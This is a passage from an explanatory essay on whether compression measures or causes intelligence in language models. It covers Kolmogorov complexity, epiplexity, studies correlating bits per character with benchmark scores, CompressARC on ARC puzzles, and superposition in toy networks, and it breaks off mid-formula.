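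The prize counts the size of the program against each entry, which rules out the systems that now predict text best. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that this makes the contest irrelevant in practice, and that it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. The essay proposes limiting computing power instead of size, and testing models on edits that people make to Wikipedia after the models are submitted, so that nobody could have memorised them. This would keep the idea that prediction measures intelligence but give up Kolmogorov complexity as the standard.

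### Why unlabelled data should help

Ilya Sutskever presented his argument about how systems learn in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He began with supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. A theorem guarantees that a model will make few errors on new data of the same kind if it makes few errors in training and has few degrees of freedom compared with the number of training examples. Learning from unlabelled data has no such guarantee. For example, training may make a model better at predicting text when its developers want it to translate or answer questions, and it is unclear why better prediction should help with those tasks.

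Let *X* be a large unlabelled dataset and *Y* the data for the task of interest. A sufficiently good compressor that receives the two files joined together will use patterns in *X* to help compress *Y*, so

*C*(*X* and *Y* together) ≤ *C*(*X*) + *C*(*Y*),

where *C* is the compressed size. If *X* takes 100 megabytes, *Y* takes 2, and the two together take 101, the missing megabyte is structure they share. Since better compression of *Y* means better prediction of *Y*, the unlabelled data have helped with the task.

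Sutskever then asked how one could be sure of getting all the help that *X* can give. The shortest program that outputs a file can't be much longer than any compressed version of the file plus the matching decompressor. If a compressor always found the shortest program, its output would therefore be longer than any rival's by at most the length of the rival's decompressor. Its user would know that nobody could have got much more out of *X*, even if *X* turned out to be useless. Nobody can build this compressor, but Sutskever suggested that training a neural network approximates it, because a network is a kind of small computer and training searches for the program it runs.

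Laura, Masi and Argerich (2017), in *From Imitation to Prediction*, used PAQ, an ordinary compressor, to show the effect of shared structure. They compressed about 10,000 favourable film reviews and, separately, about 10,000 unfavourable ones. They then assigned each new review to the set whose compressed size grew by fewer bytes when the review was added. This classified 77 percent of the new reviews correctly, compared with 71 percent for a Stanford University neural network designed for the task. The reviews in the two sets were labelled, so the experiment doesn't test whether unlabelled data help.

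The inequality holds for a good enough compressor, but the comparison with neural networks is only an analogy. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from a random starting point, and nothing guarantees that it ends near the shortest program. Some shared structure would also take too long to find in practice. Suppose *X* lists products of two huge prime numbers and *Y* lists those primes. A short program could recover *Y* from *X* by trying every possible factor, so in Kolmogorov's sense *X* contains nearly everything about *Y*. But the search would take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a fast enough method for ordinary computers.

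### Equivalence, cause or measure

These arguments support different claims. Mahoney's heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence" equates the two. Sutskever argues that compression is a cause of ability. The Hutter Prize uses compression as a measure of intelligence. A few difficult cases help show which claims are tenable.

Someone who knows that a file contains the digits of π can compress it to a very short program that prints them. Laura and colleagues point out that the hard part is recognising the digits, which the program itself cannot do. So if compression is intelligence, the intelligence must lie in finding short descriptions, not in having one. Hutter similarly distinguishes the compressor, which learns, from the decompressor, which predicts, and this is one of his reasons for requiring entrants to submit both.

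Encrypted data poses a problem for using compression to measure intelligence. Mahoney imagines a billion zero bytes encrypted with a standard cipher. Anyone with the key can describe the file in a line, but even the most intelligent person without it may find no pattern. The difference in compression reflects who has the key. A test of intelligence therefore has to use data whose patterns the systems being tested could realistically find. Mahoney thinks text qualifies because human brains can predict it.

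A lookup table is easier to deal with, because the prize counts the program's size, so a "decompressor" that contains the whole Wikipedia file gains no advantage. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Many people feel that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent, and description length also supports that view, because the table would be astronomically large.

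The last case is a compressor with no goals. The program that set the 2024 Hutter Prize record compresses Wikipedia text to 0.89 bits per character. That is below the 1.3 bits from the guessing experiments, although the comparison is loose because Wikipedia's formatting codes are easy to predict. The program can't plan a journey or answer a question. All it can achieve in any environment is a smaller file, so it has next to no intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition.

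So the claim of equivalence fails even under the theory that inspired it. Compression can still be a useful measure if the data are suitable and no model has memorised them. But the proposed link is about what *makes* language models capable, so it needs the causal claim, and a good measure needn't be a cause. For example, shoe size is a fair guide to reading ability among young children, but it doesn't affect how well they read.

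### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Chollet argues that skill at a task is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge, and the system may be no better at learning anything new.

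Suppose two models compress Wikipedia equally well, but one was trained on 10 gigabytes of text and the other on 10 terabytes. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and do equally well on new tasks.

Chollet also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but to measure how hard it is to generalise. He takes the shortest program that handles the training examples and counts the extra bits needed to describe a program that handles the test. If many are needed, the shortest summary of past experience isn't enough. Someone who has only driven in Britain could summarise the experience as "keep left". The rule "keep to the same side as everyone else" is longer and no better in Britain, but it also works in France.

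A defender of the compression hypothesis can reply that Solomonoff induction keeps the longer rule at a lower weight, and that a few minutes of French traffic would make it outweigh the shorter one. A prequential code is also shorter for a model that learns efficiently, because every bad prediction along the way adds to its length. Suppose two models need 2 bits per character while learning and 1 bit afterwards. If one takes a million characters to learn and the other ten million, the slower model's code is 9 million bits longer. The size of the initial program accounts for built-in knowledge. Hutter's FAQ claims on similar grounds that sequential compression covers learning from few examples and transferring skills between tasks.

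This reply answers much of the objection to final compression rates. It is less convincing about new tasks, because a model shortens its code for one body of text mostly by learning the patterns common in that text. It could learn those patterns quickly and still adapt badly to a game it had never encountered. Sutskever later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Since language models compress text far better than people can, compression as they now achieve it doesn't produce human-like generalisation.

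### Limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI leave out the time a computation takes. With unlimited time, compressing well requires no insight. One could run every program up to a given length, a few steps at a time, and keep the shortest one that prints the file.

The best possible compression of the Wikipedia file might contain nothing we would recognise as knowledge. Hutter notes in his FAQ that if the universe follows computable laws from a simple beginning, a program of perhaps a few kilobytes could simulate it, find the file inside the simulation and print it. That program would contain no grammar, history or geography. The usual theoretical penalty for slowness wouldn't exclude it, because the penalty is only one bit for every doubling of the running time, which comes to 332 bits for 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

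Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a strict time limit instead. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of some data *X* within the limit, they choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*).

This is a two-part code as in the minimum description length principle, but with a limit on the program's running time. The length of the best program is the **epiplexity** of the data, which measures the structure an observer with that much computing power can learn. The second term is the **time-bounded entropy**, which measures what the observer still can't predict. Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every outcome the same probability. An endlessly alternating string has little of either. Data with high epiplexity contain patterns that take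 a long program to describe, but the better predictions save more bits than the extra program length adds.

The definition handles encryption well. Mazor and colleagues' counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed into a longer output that looks random. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for long enough seeds, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant. This means that even a highly intelligent observer has almost nothing to learn from the output without the seed.

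A time limit can also increase the amount there is to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells of a grid are on or off at the next step. Some groups of cells, such as "gliders", keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power needs only the rules, which it can apply to every cell. An observer with less power does better to learn what kinds of objects appear and how they move, which may take a longer description than the rules. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned large networks by playing board games against itself, even though the rules of those games are short.

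This gives the causal claim a better foundation than Kolmogorov complexity does. A system that can't calculate everything from first principles has to find shortcuts, and some of those may be useful for other tasks. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, and doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. Their theorem that high-epiplexity data exist is weak. It assumes that one-way functions exist and shows only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, much more slowly than it appears to grow for some natural data.

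Finzi and colleagues also report that some ways of ordering the same data led to a worse training loss, but the models extracted more structure and did better on unfamiliar tasks. Since a worse training loss means the model compressed its training data less well, this counts against judging models by total code length alone.

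## Whether models that compress better are more capable

In theory, a program can compress text well and be unable to do anything else. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real language models. They measured how well 31 models compress new text and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

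### The correlation across 31 models

The 31 models have between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights. Nineteen are general-purpose, nine specialise in programming and three in mathematics. The study includes only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, because instruction training makes a model poor at compressing ordinary text.

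A model's compression score is inflated if the test text was in its training data, and developers rarely publish that data. Huang and colleagues therefore collected the newest text available. They took 131 million characters of web pages and 101 million characters of mathematics papers from September and October 2023, and 98 million characters of code, mainly in Python, from June to September 2023. Some overlap probably remained. The papers describing two of the models, Jamba and StarCoder2, appeared in 2024, so those models could have been trained on some of the same text.

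For each model, the researchers divided the code length of the text by its number of characters. Some models can use much more of the preceding text than others, which makes prediction easier, so the researchers limited all of them to a window of 1,900 tokens. They moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time, so that nearly every token had plenty of text before it.

The table shows how closely the average scores followed the bits per character. A correlation of −1 means all models lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The last column is the typical distance of a model's score from the line.

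| Area | Number of benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Programming | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |

The differences in compression behind these figures are small. At 0.649 bits per character, Falcon 7B would compress the web pages to 10.6 megabytes, and it averaged 47.9 percent on the knowledge benchmarks. Llama 2 70B, at 0.527 bits per character, would compress them to 8.6 megabytes, and it averaged 63.1 percent.

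The correlation is just as strong on benchmarks where models have to write their answers as on the four where a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Choosing answers by probability could build in part of the correlation on those four. The correlation is −0.951 for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions with written answers, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely ending to a passage. Most HellaSwag scores are close to or above 80 percent, which leaves less room for models to differ.

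The type of text matters more. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used compression of code to predict knowledge scores, or compression of web pages to predict mathematics scores. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. These results link each skill to how well a model compresses text that draws on that skill, but they don't show that compression of any one body of text measures general intelligence.

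The mathematics figure leaves out Alibaba's three Qwen models. They gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable words in two of the benchmarks, which suggests that their training data included some of the questions. With the Qwen models included, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.89.

### A curve instead of a line

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmarks scored base models unfairly. Some base models can solve a problem but fail the test because they write the answer in the wrong format, while others score higher than they should because their developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data. On one benchmark, 136 responses from the 3-billion-parameter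 StarCoder2 contained no usable code.

The researchers therefore gave every model a short extra round of training, called Format Annealing, on 4,995 examples rewritten in the format of the tests. The examples came from sources that the models' pretraining data probably already covered. Training stopped once no more than 1 percent of a model's responses were empty, or after four passes through the examples. StarCoder2's empty responses fell from 136 to 1. The aim was to teach the format without adding knowledge. However, some examples were solved programming puzzles, and a weak model may have learned more than just the format from them.

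Xuyang and colleagues then tested how well the models could write, repair and explain code and predict what it does, in several programming languages. To measure compression, they used 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the average score fell in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if a reduction of 0.05 raised a score from 20 to 30 percent, another reduction of 0.05 would raise it to 45 percent. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

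Over a short range, such a curve looks almost straight, which the researchers think explains the earlier result. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line. But the first figure seems to be measured on the logarithm of the score and the second on the score itself, so the curve may not be twice as accurate. The fit was looser for single tasks, especially repairing code, and for the database query language SQL. On one benchmark covering many programming languages, a 1.5-billion-parameter model far outscored an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family because it did better in C and C++.

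### Equal compression, unequal scores

A strong correlation across many models still allows large differences between two of them. These pairs come from the results of Huang and colleagues.

| Area | Model | Bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Deepseek-coder 1.3B | 0.316 | 32.0 |
| Programming | Falcon 40B | 0.320 | 20.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 72B | 0.415 | 58.1 |
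| Mathematics | Llemma 34B | 0.416 | 42.3 |

Qwen's training data probably included test questions, which could explain its lead. The researchers suspect that Deepseek-coder's training data included material that helped with two of the programming tests, but they could not check.

Two models with the same code length can also score differently on a benchmark without any leak, because code length is a total and the score depends on how the bits are spread across questions. Suppose model A gives the right answer to each of two questions a probability of 1/8, which takes 3 + 3 = 6 bits. Model B gives one right answer a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/32, which takes 1 + 5 = 6 bits. If each model answers each question once, A gets 0.25 answers right on average and B gets 0.53. If each model gets eight tries per question and any correct try counts, A averages 1.31 and B averages 1.22. Which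 model scores higher can therefore depend on how many tries the test allows.

*The Coverage Principle* (Block et al., 2025) develops this point mathematically. Cross-entropy can predict task performance poorly, so the paper studies "coverage", which is based on how much probability a model gives to good responses. It proves that coverage determines whether methods such as generating many answers and picking the best can succeed, and that training on next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, even though the loss doesn't measure it well. This supports a weaker version of the causal claim, in which learning to predict text improves a model in ways that its compression rate only partly reflects.

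Several experiments have deliberately produced models that compress equally well but differ in capability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Models trained in the ordinary way also did better than models trained to the same loss with an adversarial method. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to the lowest achievable.

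In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained five groups of models, varying only the weight decay within each group. Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, and its usual value is 0.1. They then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on particular tasks. In four of the five groups, the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not give the best results on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

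The length of the training passages can have a similar effect. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the window, the amount of text a model could use at once. The loss on other texts was lowest with windows of around 8,192 tokens, but scores on language understanding and on questions answered from memory peaked at around 2,048. Lengthening the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens therefore improved compression but lowered test scores. The researchers attribute this to models predicting from the extra text in the window, so that training puts less knowledge into their weights. They also found evidence that scores peaked at a shorter window partly because the test questions were short.

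These experiments are stronger evidence against a simple causal claim than the pairs in the table, because they compare models with the same training data and, in most cases, the same size. But the general trend holds despite the exceptions. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares ways of training networks whose weight matrices have fewer independent values. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8. One method had the lowest perplexity at every model size but did worse than another in several categories of task. Across 90 saved models, however, perplexity alone predicted performance with a correlation of about 0.87.

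### Training after pretraining

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can raise benchmark scores a lot without making the model better at compressing general text. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores by more than 10 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, but left scores on TriviaQA unchanged.

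*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared two ways of adding information about words and concepts during post-training. Models whose perplexity improved more also tended to gain more accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.30, and the second could easily be due to chance. Some models gained accuracy with little or no improvement in perplexity, while others improved in perplexity without gaining accuracy. Differences in pretraining perplexity can also matter less after fine-tuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with very different pretraining perplexities performed about equally well after fine-tuning on language tasks.

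Engineers also often use perplexity to check models they have shrunk by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. This is another sense of compression, in which the weights take up less space and predictions usually get slightly worse. For financial models, *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports that perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the shrinking methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions about numbers. One method preserved much of a model's ability to classify texts but largely removed its ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single perplexity figure can't show.

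A defender of the compression hypothesis could argue that fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The work on coverage fits this view, because a model can't be rewarded for good answers that it practically never produces. Even then, a base model's compression rate would be only a rough measure of what it could learn to do, rather than of what it can do now.

### When loss predicts scores

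In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often scores improve predictably as the loss falls. They did on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The relationship between loss and benchmark performance also depended on the text used to measure the loss. The study included models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When researchers measured loss on C4, models with the same loss did about equally well on HellaSwag, whichever collection they were trained on. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss even reversed which training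 collection looked better.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the correlation of −0.93, because the two studies looked at different things. Huang and colleagues used well-trained models that could already do the tasks, chose text to match each skill, and averaged over several benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time, including some that the models could barely do. They also found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one experiment because the models' losses were too similar, but did show one in another experiment with a wider range of losses. Averaging over benchmarks and including a wide range of models make a correlation look stronger, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a small saving in bits will improve a particular skill.

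*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) finds that loss is a better guide when models share the same training data. Using more than 6,000 saved models, the researchers varied one aspect of training at a time and compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models with the same training data and the same loss on general text had nearly the same loss on the answers. Size, tokenizer and architecture had little effect on this relationship, even when the comparison was between transformers, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, a quite different one. Changing the training data shifted the relationship substantially.

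But the loss on a correct answer is itself a code length, so this is mostly evidence that models that compress one kind of text well tend to compress another kind well. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on a set of science questions, although its loss on the answers followed the same curve as on other tests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) interprets the finding more broadly, as showing that models with the same perplexity and training data have the same capabilities, and relies on this in its own experiments. The results on weight decay suggest at least one limit, since models with similar losses may perform alike before fine-tuning but gain different amounts from it.

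### Size and data as common causes

Making a model larger or training it on more text lowers its loss and usually raises its benchmark scores. Loss and scores would therefore be correlated across models even if better compression did not itself improve ability. For example, more parameters might let a network predict common phrases more accurately and, separately, carry out longer calculations.

Comparing models of similar size reduces the effect of size. The largest size class tested by Huang and colleagues has six general-purpose models, with 50 to 72 billion parameters. Among these, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3 for knowledge and −0.6 for programming. For mathematics, it is about −0.9 with Qwen left out. The samples are very small, and the six knowledge scores lie within 2.2 points of one another, so random variation could hide a real relation. Size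 may therefore explain much of the correlation for knowledge, but it is unlikely to explain all of it for mathematics.

The effect of data is harder to separate from the effect of compression. If developers add more mathematics papers to the training data, the model will compress mathematics papers better and probably solve more problems. The better compression may have produced the ability, or both may have come from training on more mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results support the second explanation at least in part, because changing the data affected the loss on test answers even when the loss on general text stayed the same.

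To support the causal claim, researchers would have to improve compression while holding size, data and other influences fixed, and find that ability also rises. The experiments on weight decay and training windows come close to this, and in them better compression sometimes goes with lower scores. These results don't show that learning to compress is useless, since all of these models gained their abilities by training to predict text. Researchers also can't use a correlation across whole models to determine which part of a network lowered its loss, or whether superposition was responsible.

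Both studies that measured the correlation used open models from 2024 or earlier, so it is also unclear whether the most capable models of 2026 fit the same line or curve. To check a closed model, an outsider would need the probability it assigned to every token of a chosen text. A service that returns only the model's answers, or only the probabilities of words the model wrote, doesn't provide this. The probabilities should also come from the base model, but developers of closed models usually offer access only to a version they have trained further.

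### Solving puzzles by compressing them

A different kind of evidence comes from using compression to solve problems directly. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed around his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

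Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle, with the solution removed. They start from the idea that the shortest program that prints all the known grids and any answer for the missing one will probably print the correct answer. Storing the puzzle's rule once takes fewer bits than storing each grid separately, and the rule also determines the missing grid.

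Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC adjusts a network instead. The network takes in a set of random numbers, *z*, and outputs a probability for each possible colour of every cell. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths:

bits needed to specify *z* + bits needed to correct the known grids.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution *z* is drawn from and plain random noise. It is zero if *z* carries no information about the puzzle. The second is the cross-entropy of the known grids, which is zero if the network predicts every cell with certainty. The missing grid doesn't count towards either term. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, the system samples its answers from the network's probabilities for the missing grid.

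By default, the network treats all colours alike, and rotated and mirrored grids alike, so it can't store a fact such as "boxes at the top are red" in its weights alone. It has to put that fact in *z*, which adds to the code length. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After about 350 steps the network was giving most boxes the right colour. At the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of *z* still contained information, and these recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction.

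CompressARC only approximates the principle of minimum description length. The quantity it minimises leaves out the weights, which would take about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Eight uncompressed grids of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours take only about 24,000 bits. Liao and Gu also penalised errors in the known grids more heavily than the bits in *z*, because this worked better.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of the training puzzles. It won third prize for papers in a 2025 contest, and the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the generalisation of such a small network remarkable. The paper compares its result with those of other methods, some tested on different sets of puzzles.

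| Method | Training data | Score, percent | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75 | Public |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20 | Public |
| Brute-force search for rules | None | 40 | Private |
| HRM, a small specialised network | Many ARC puzzles | 40.3 | Public |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5 | Semi-private |

The o3 score dates from 2024, so CompressARC could not match large pretrained models even when it appeared. But it shows that a system can solve some unfamiliar problems by compressing very little data, without knowledge learned from other examples.

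It is less certain how much of this is due to compression. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design the network, and its built-in operations, such as shifting a pattern by one cell or extending it along a row, suit these puzzles. The brute-force search, which uses no neural network, solved twice as large a share of its puzzles. U-Net did far worse with the same data, but it differs from CompressARC in its design as well as in what it minimises. A more direct comparison would be to train CompressARC's network with and without the penalty on *z* and count the puzzles each version solves.

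## How a network represents more features than it has dimensions

Premise 4 of the argument is that neural networks use superposition to represent more features than they have dimensions. It concerns a model's internal representations, whereas code lengths and benchmark scores describe its behavior. How well superposition works depends on how often features are active together and on how the rest of the network reads their values.

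### Two conditions

The definition of **superposition** that Shi and colleagues use comes from Prieto and colleagues and sets two conditions for a set of features:

1. Every feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, which means that the two are not at right angles.
2. A single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set from the activation vector, to within a stated error.

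A decoder here is any rule for calculating feature values from an activation vector. Its score on a feature is the share of the variance it recovers, which is 1 minus the ratio of its average squared error to the variance of the feature's value. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average value scores 0.

The definition requires that features be recoverable. Otherwise, a million arrows drawn on a sheet of paper would count as two dimensions representing a million features. The definition also allows features to overlap in a layer with enough dimensions to give each its own, but the argument depends on the case where *d*, the number of features, is greater than *m*, the layer's width.

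### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has a single neuron and there are two features, "in French" and "mentions a dog". Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability *p* = 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The layer could represent only "in French". A decoder that always outputs 0 for "mentions a dog" is then wrong by 1 on 5 percent of inputs, so the average squared error is *p* = 0.05.

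Alternatively, the layer can store French as +1 and dogs as −1. The decoder then reads the neuron with a **ReLU** (rectified linear unit), a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the neuron's value is *h*, the reading for French is ReLU(*h*) and the reading for dogs is ReLU(−*h*).

| Input | Probability | Neuron's value | Reading for French | Reading for dogs |
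|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only for a French text about a dog, which occurs with probability *p*² = 0.0025. Both readings are then off by 1, so the expected total error is 2*p*² = 0.005, a tenth of the error from ignoring dogs. Each feature has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0475, so the decoder recovers 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 95 percent of it. Sharing gives a smaller error than dropping a feature when 2*p*² is less than *p*, so when *p* is below one half.

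The result depends on the ReLU, because sharing a neuron does not reduce the total error when the readout is linear. A linear readout can only multiply the neuron's value by a fixed number and add a constant. The best one for French is 0.05 + *h*/2, which gives 0.55 when only French is active and −0.45 when only the dog is. It recovers 50 percent of the variance, however rare the features are. The total error for the two features is 0.0475, the same as if the layer stored one feature perfectly and the decoder always output the average for the other.

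Researchers often look for features with a **linear probe**, a linear readout trained to detect a property chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor result from such a probe doesn't show that the feature is missing, because a nonlinear decoder might recover it almost perfectly.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether training would find arrangements of this kind. In their toy model, the input *x* is a list of *d* feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* dimensions and tries to restore it:

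*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction. *W*ᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to store it. The biases *b* shift the readings up or down. Training minimises the average over inputs of

Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. It stands for the fact that some features matter more than others to a network's task.

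Before the ReLU, the reading for feature *i* is

|*w*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum covers all the other features. This sum is the **interference**. It is zero if the other active features are at right angles to feature *i*. If it is negative and feature *i* is inactive, the ReLU removes it at no cost. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the readings of active features, and the trained networks compensated by making their directions longer.

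Without the ReLU, the network always kept the *m* most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions behaved like the smaller network described earlier, storing more than 5 features only when the features were sparse. As the features became rarer, the less important ones shared dimensions first, and eventually even the most important ones did.

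Sparsity helps because the worst errors occur when several features are active at once. If each feature is active with a small probability *p*, a given pair is active together with probability *p*², which falls much faster than *p* as features become rarer. Superposition represents more features by giving up the ability to represent combinations that rarely occur. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains this trade-off by counting patterns. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 patterns. They can represent 16 coloured shapes if only one appears at a time, or four properties that can occur in any combination. But they can't represent 16 properties in any combination, because that would take 65,536 patterns.

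A feature's importance helps determine whether representing it is worth the interference. In the example of French and dogs, let errors about French have an importance of 1 and errors about dogs an importance of *I*. The expected loss is *Ip* from dropping dogs, *p* from dropping French, and (1 + *I*)*p*² from sharing the neuron. With *p* = 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss when *I* is between 1/19 and 19. With *p* = 0.4, it does so only when *I* is between 2/3 and 3/2. Outside these ranges, the loss is lowest when the neuron represents only the more important feature.

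Elhage and colleagues made a similar calculation for their own data and trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks' arrangement changed abruptly across these combinations, roughly where, by their calculation, a different arrangement began to give the lowest loss.

### Shapes

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions. The directions settled into small groups with regular shapes.

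| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a box with its top twisted by 45 degrees. Groups of features lie at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with others in its own group. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were stable over a wide range of sparsity, and features packed more densely as they became rarer.

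The triangle shows both the benefit and the limit of sharing dimensions. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If one feature has the value 1 and the other two are inactive, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. But if all three features have the value 1, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. The vector is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

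Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model. Later work by Shi and colleagues supports this caution. They report that a different loss produced one large block of overlapping features, and that correlated features produced clusters and rings.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model at larger scale, with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks had directions for more features than they had dimensions, but they barely represented the remaining features, even though all the features were equally common and equally important. Wider networks stored more features, and beyond a critical width they stored them all.

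The width needed to represent *d* features, with *k* active on average, grows roughly as *k* log(*d*/*k*). For 10,000 features with 50 active, that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, multiplied by a constant. When some features were more common than others, the network gave directions to the common ones first. Superposition therefore lowers the width at which dropping features stops being worthwhile, but a narrow network still drops some.

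### How small the overlaps can be

If *d* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, with *d* greater than *m*, some pair must have an overlap of at least

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))),

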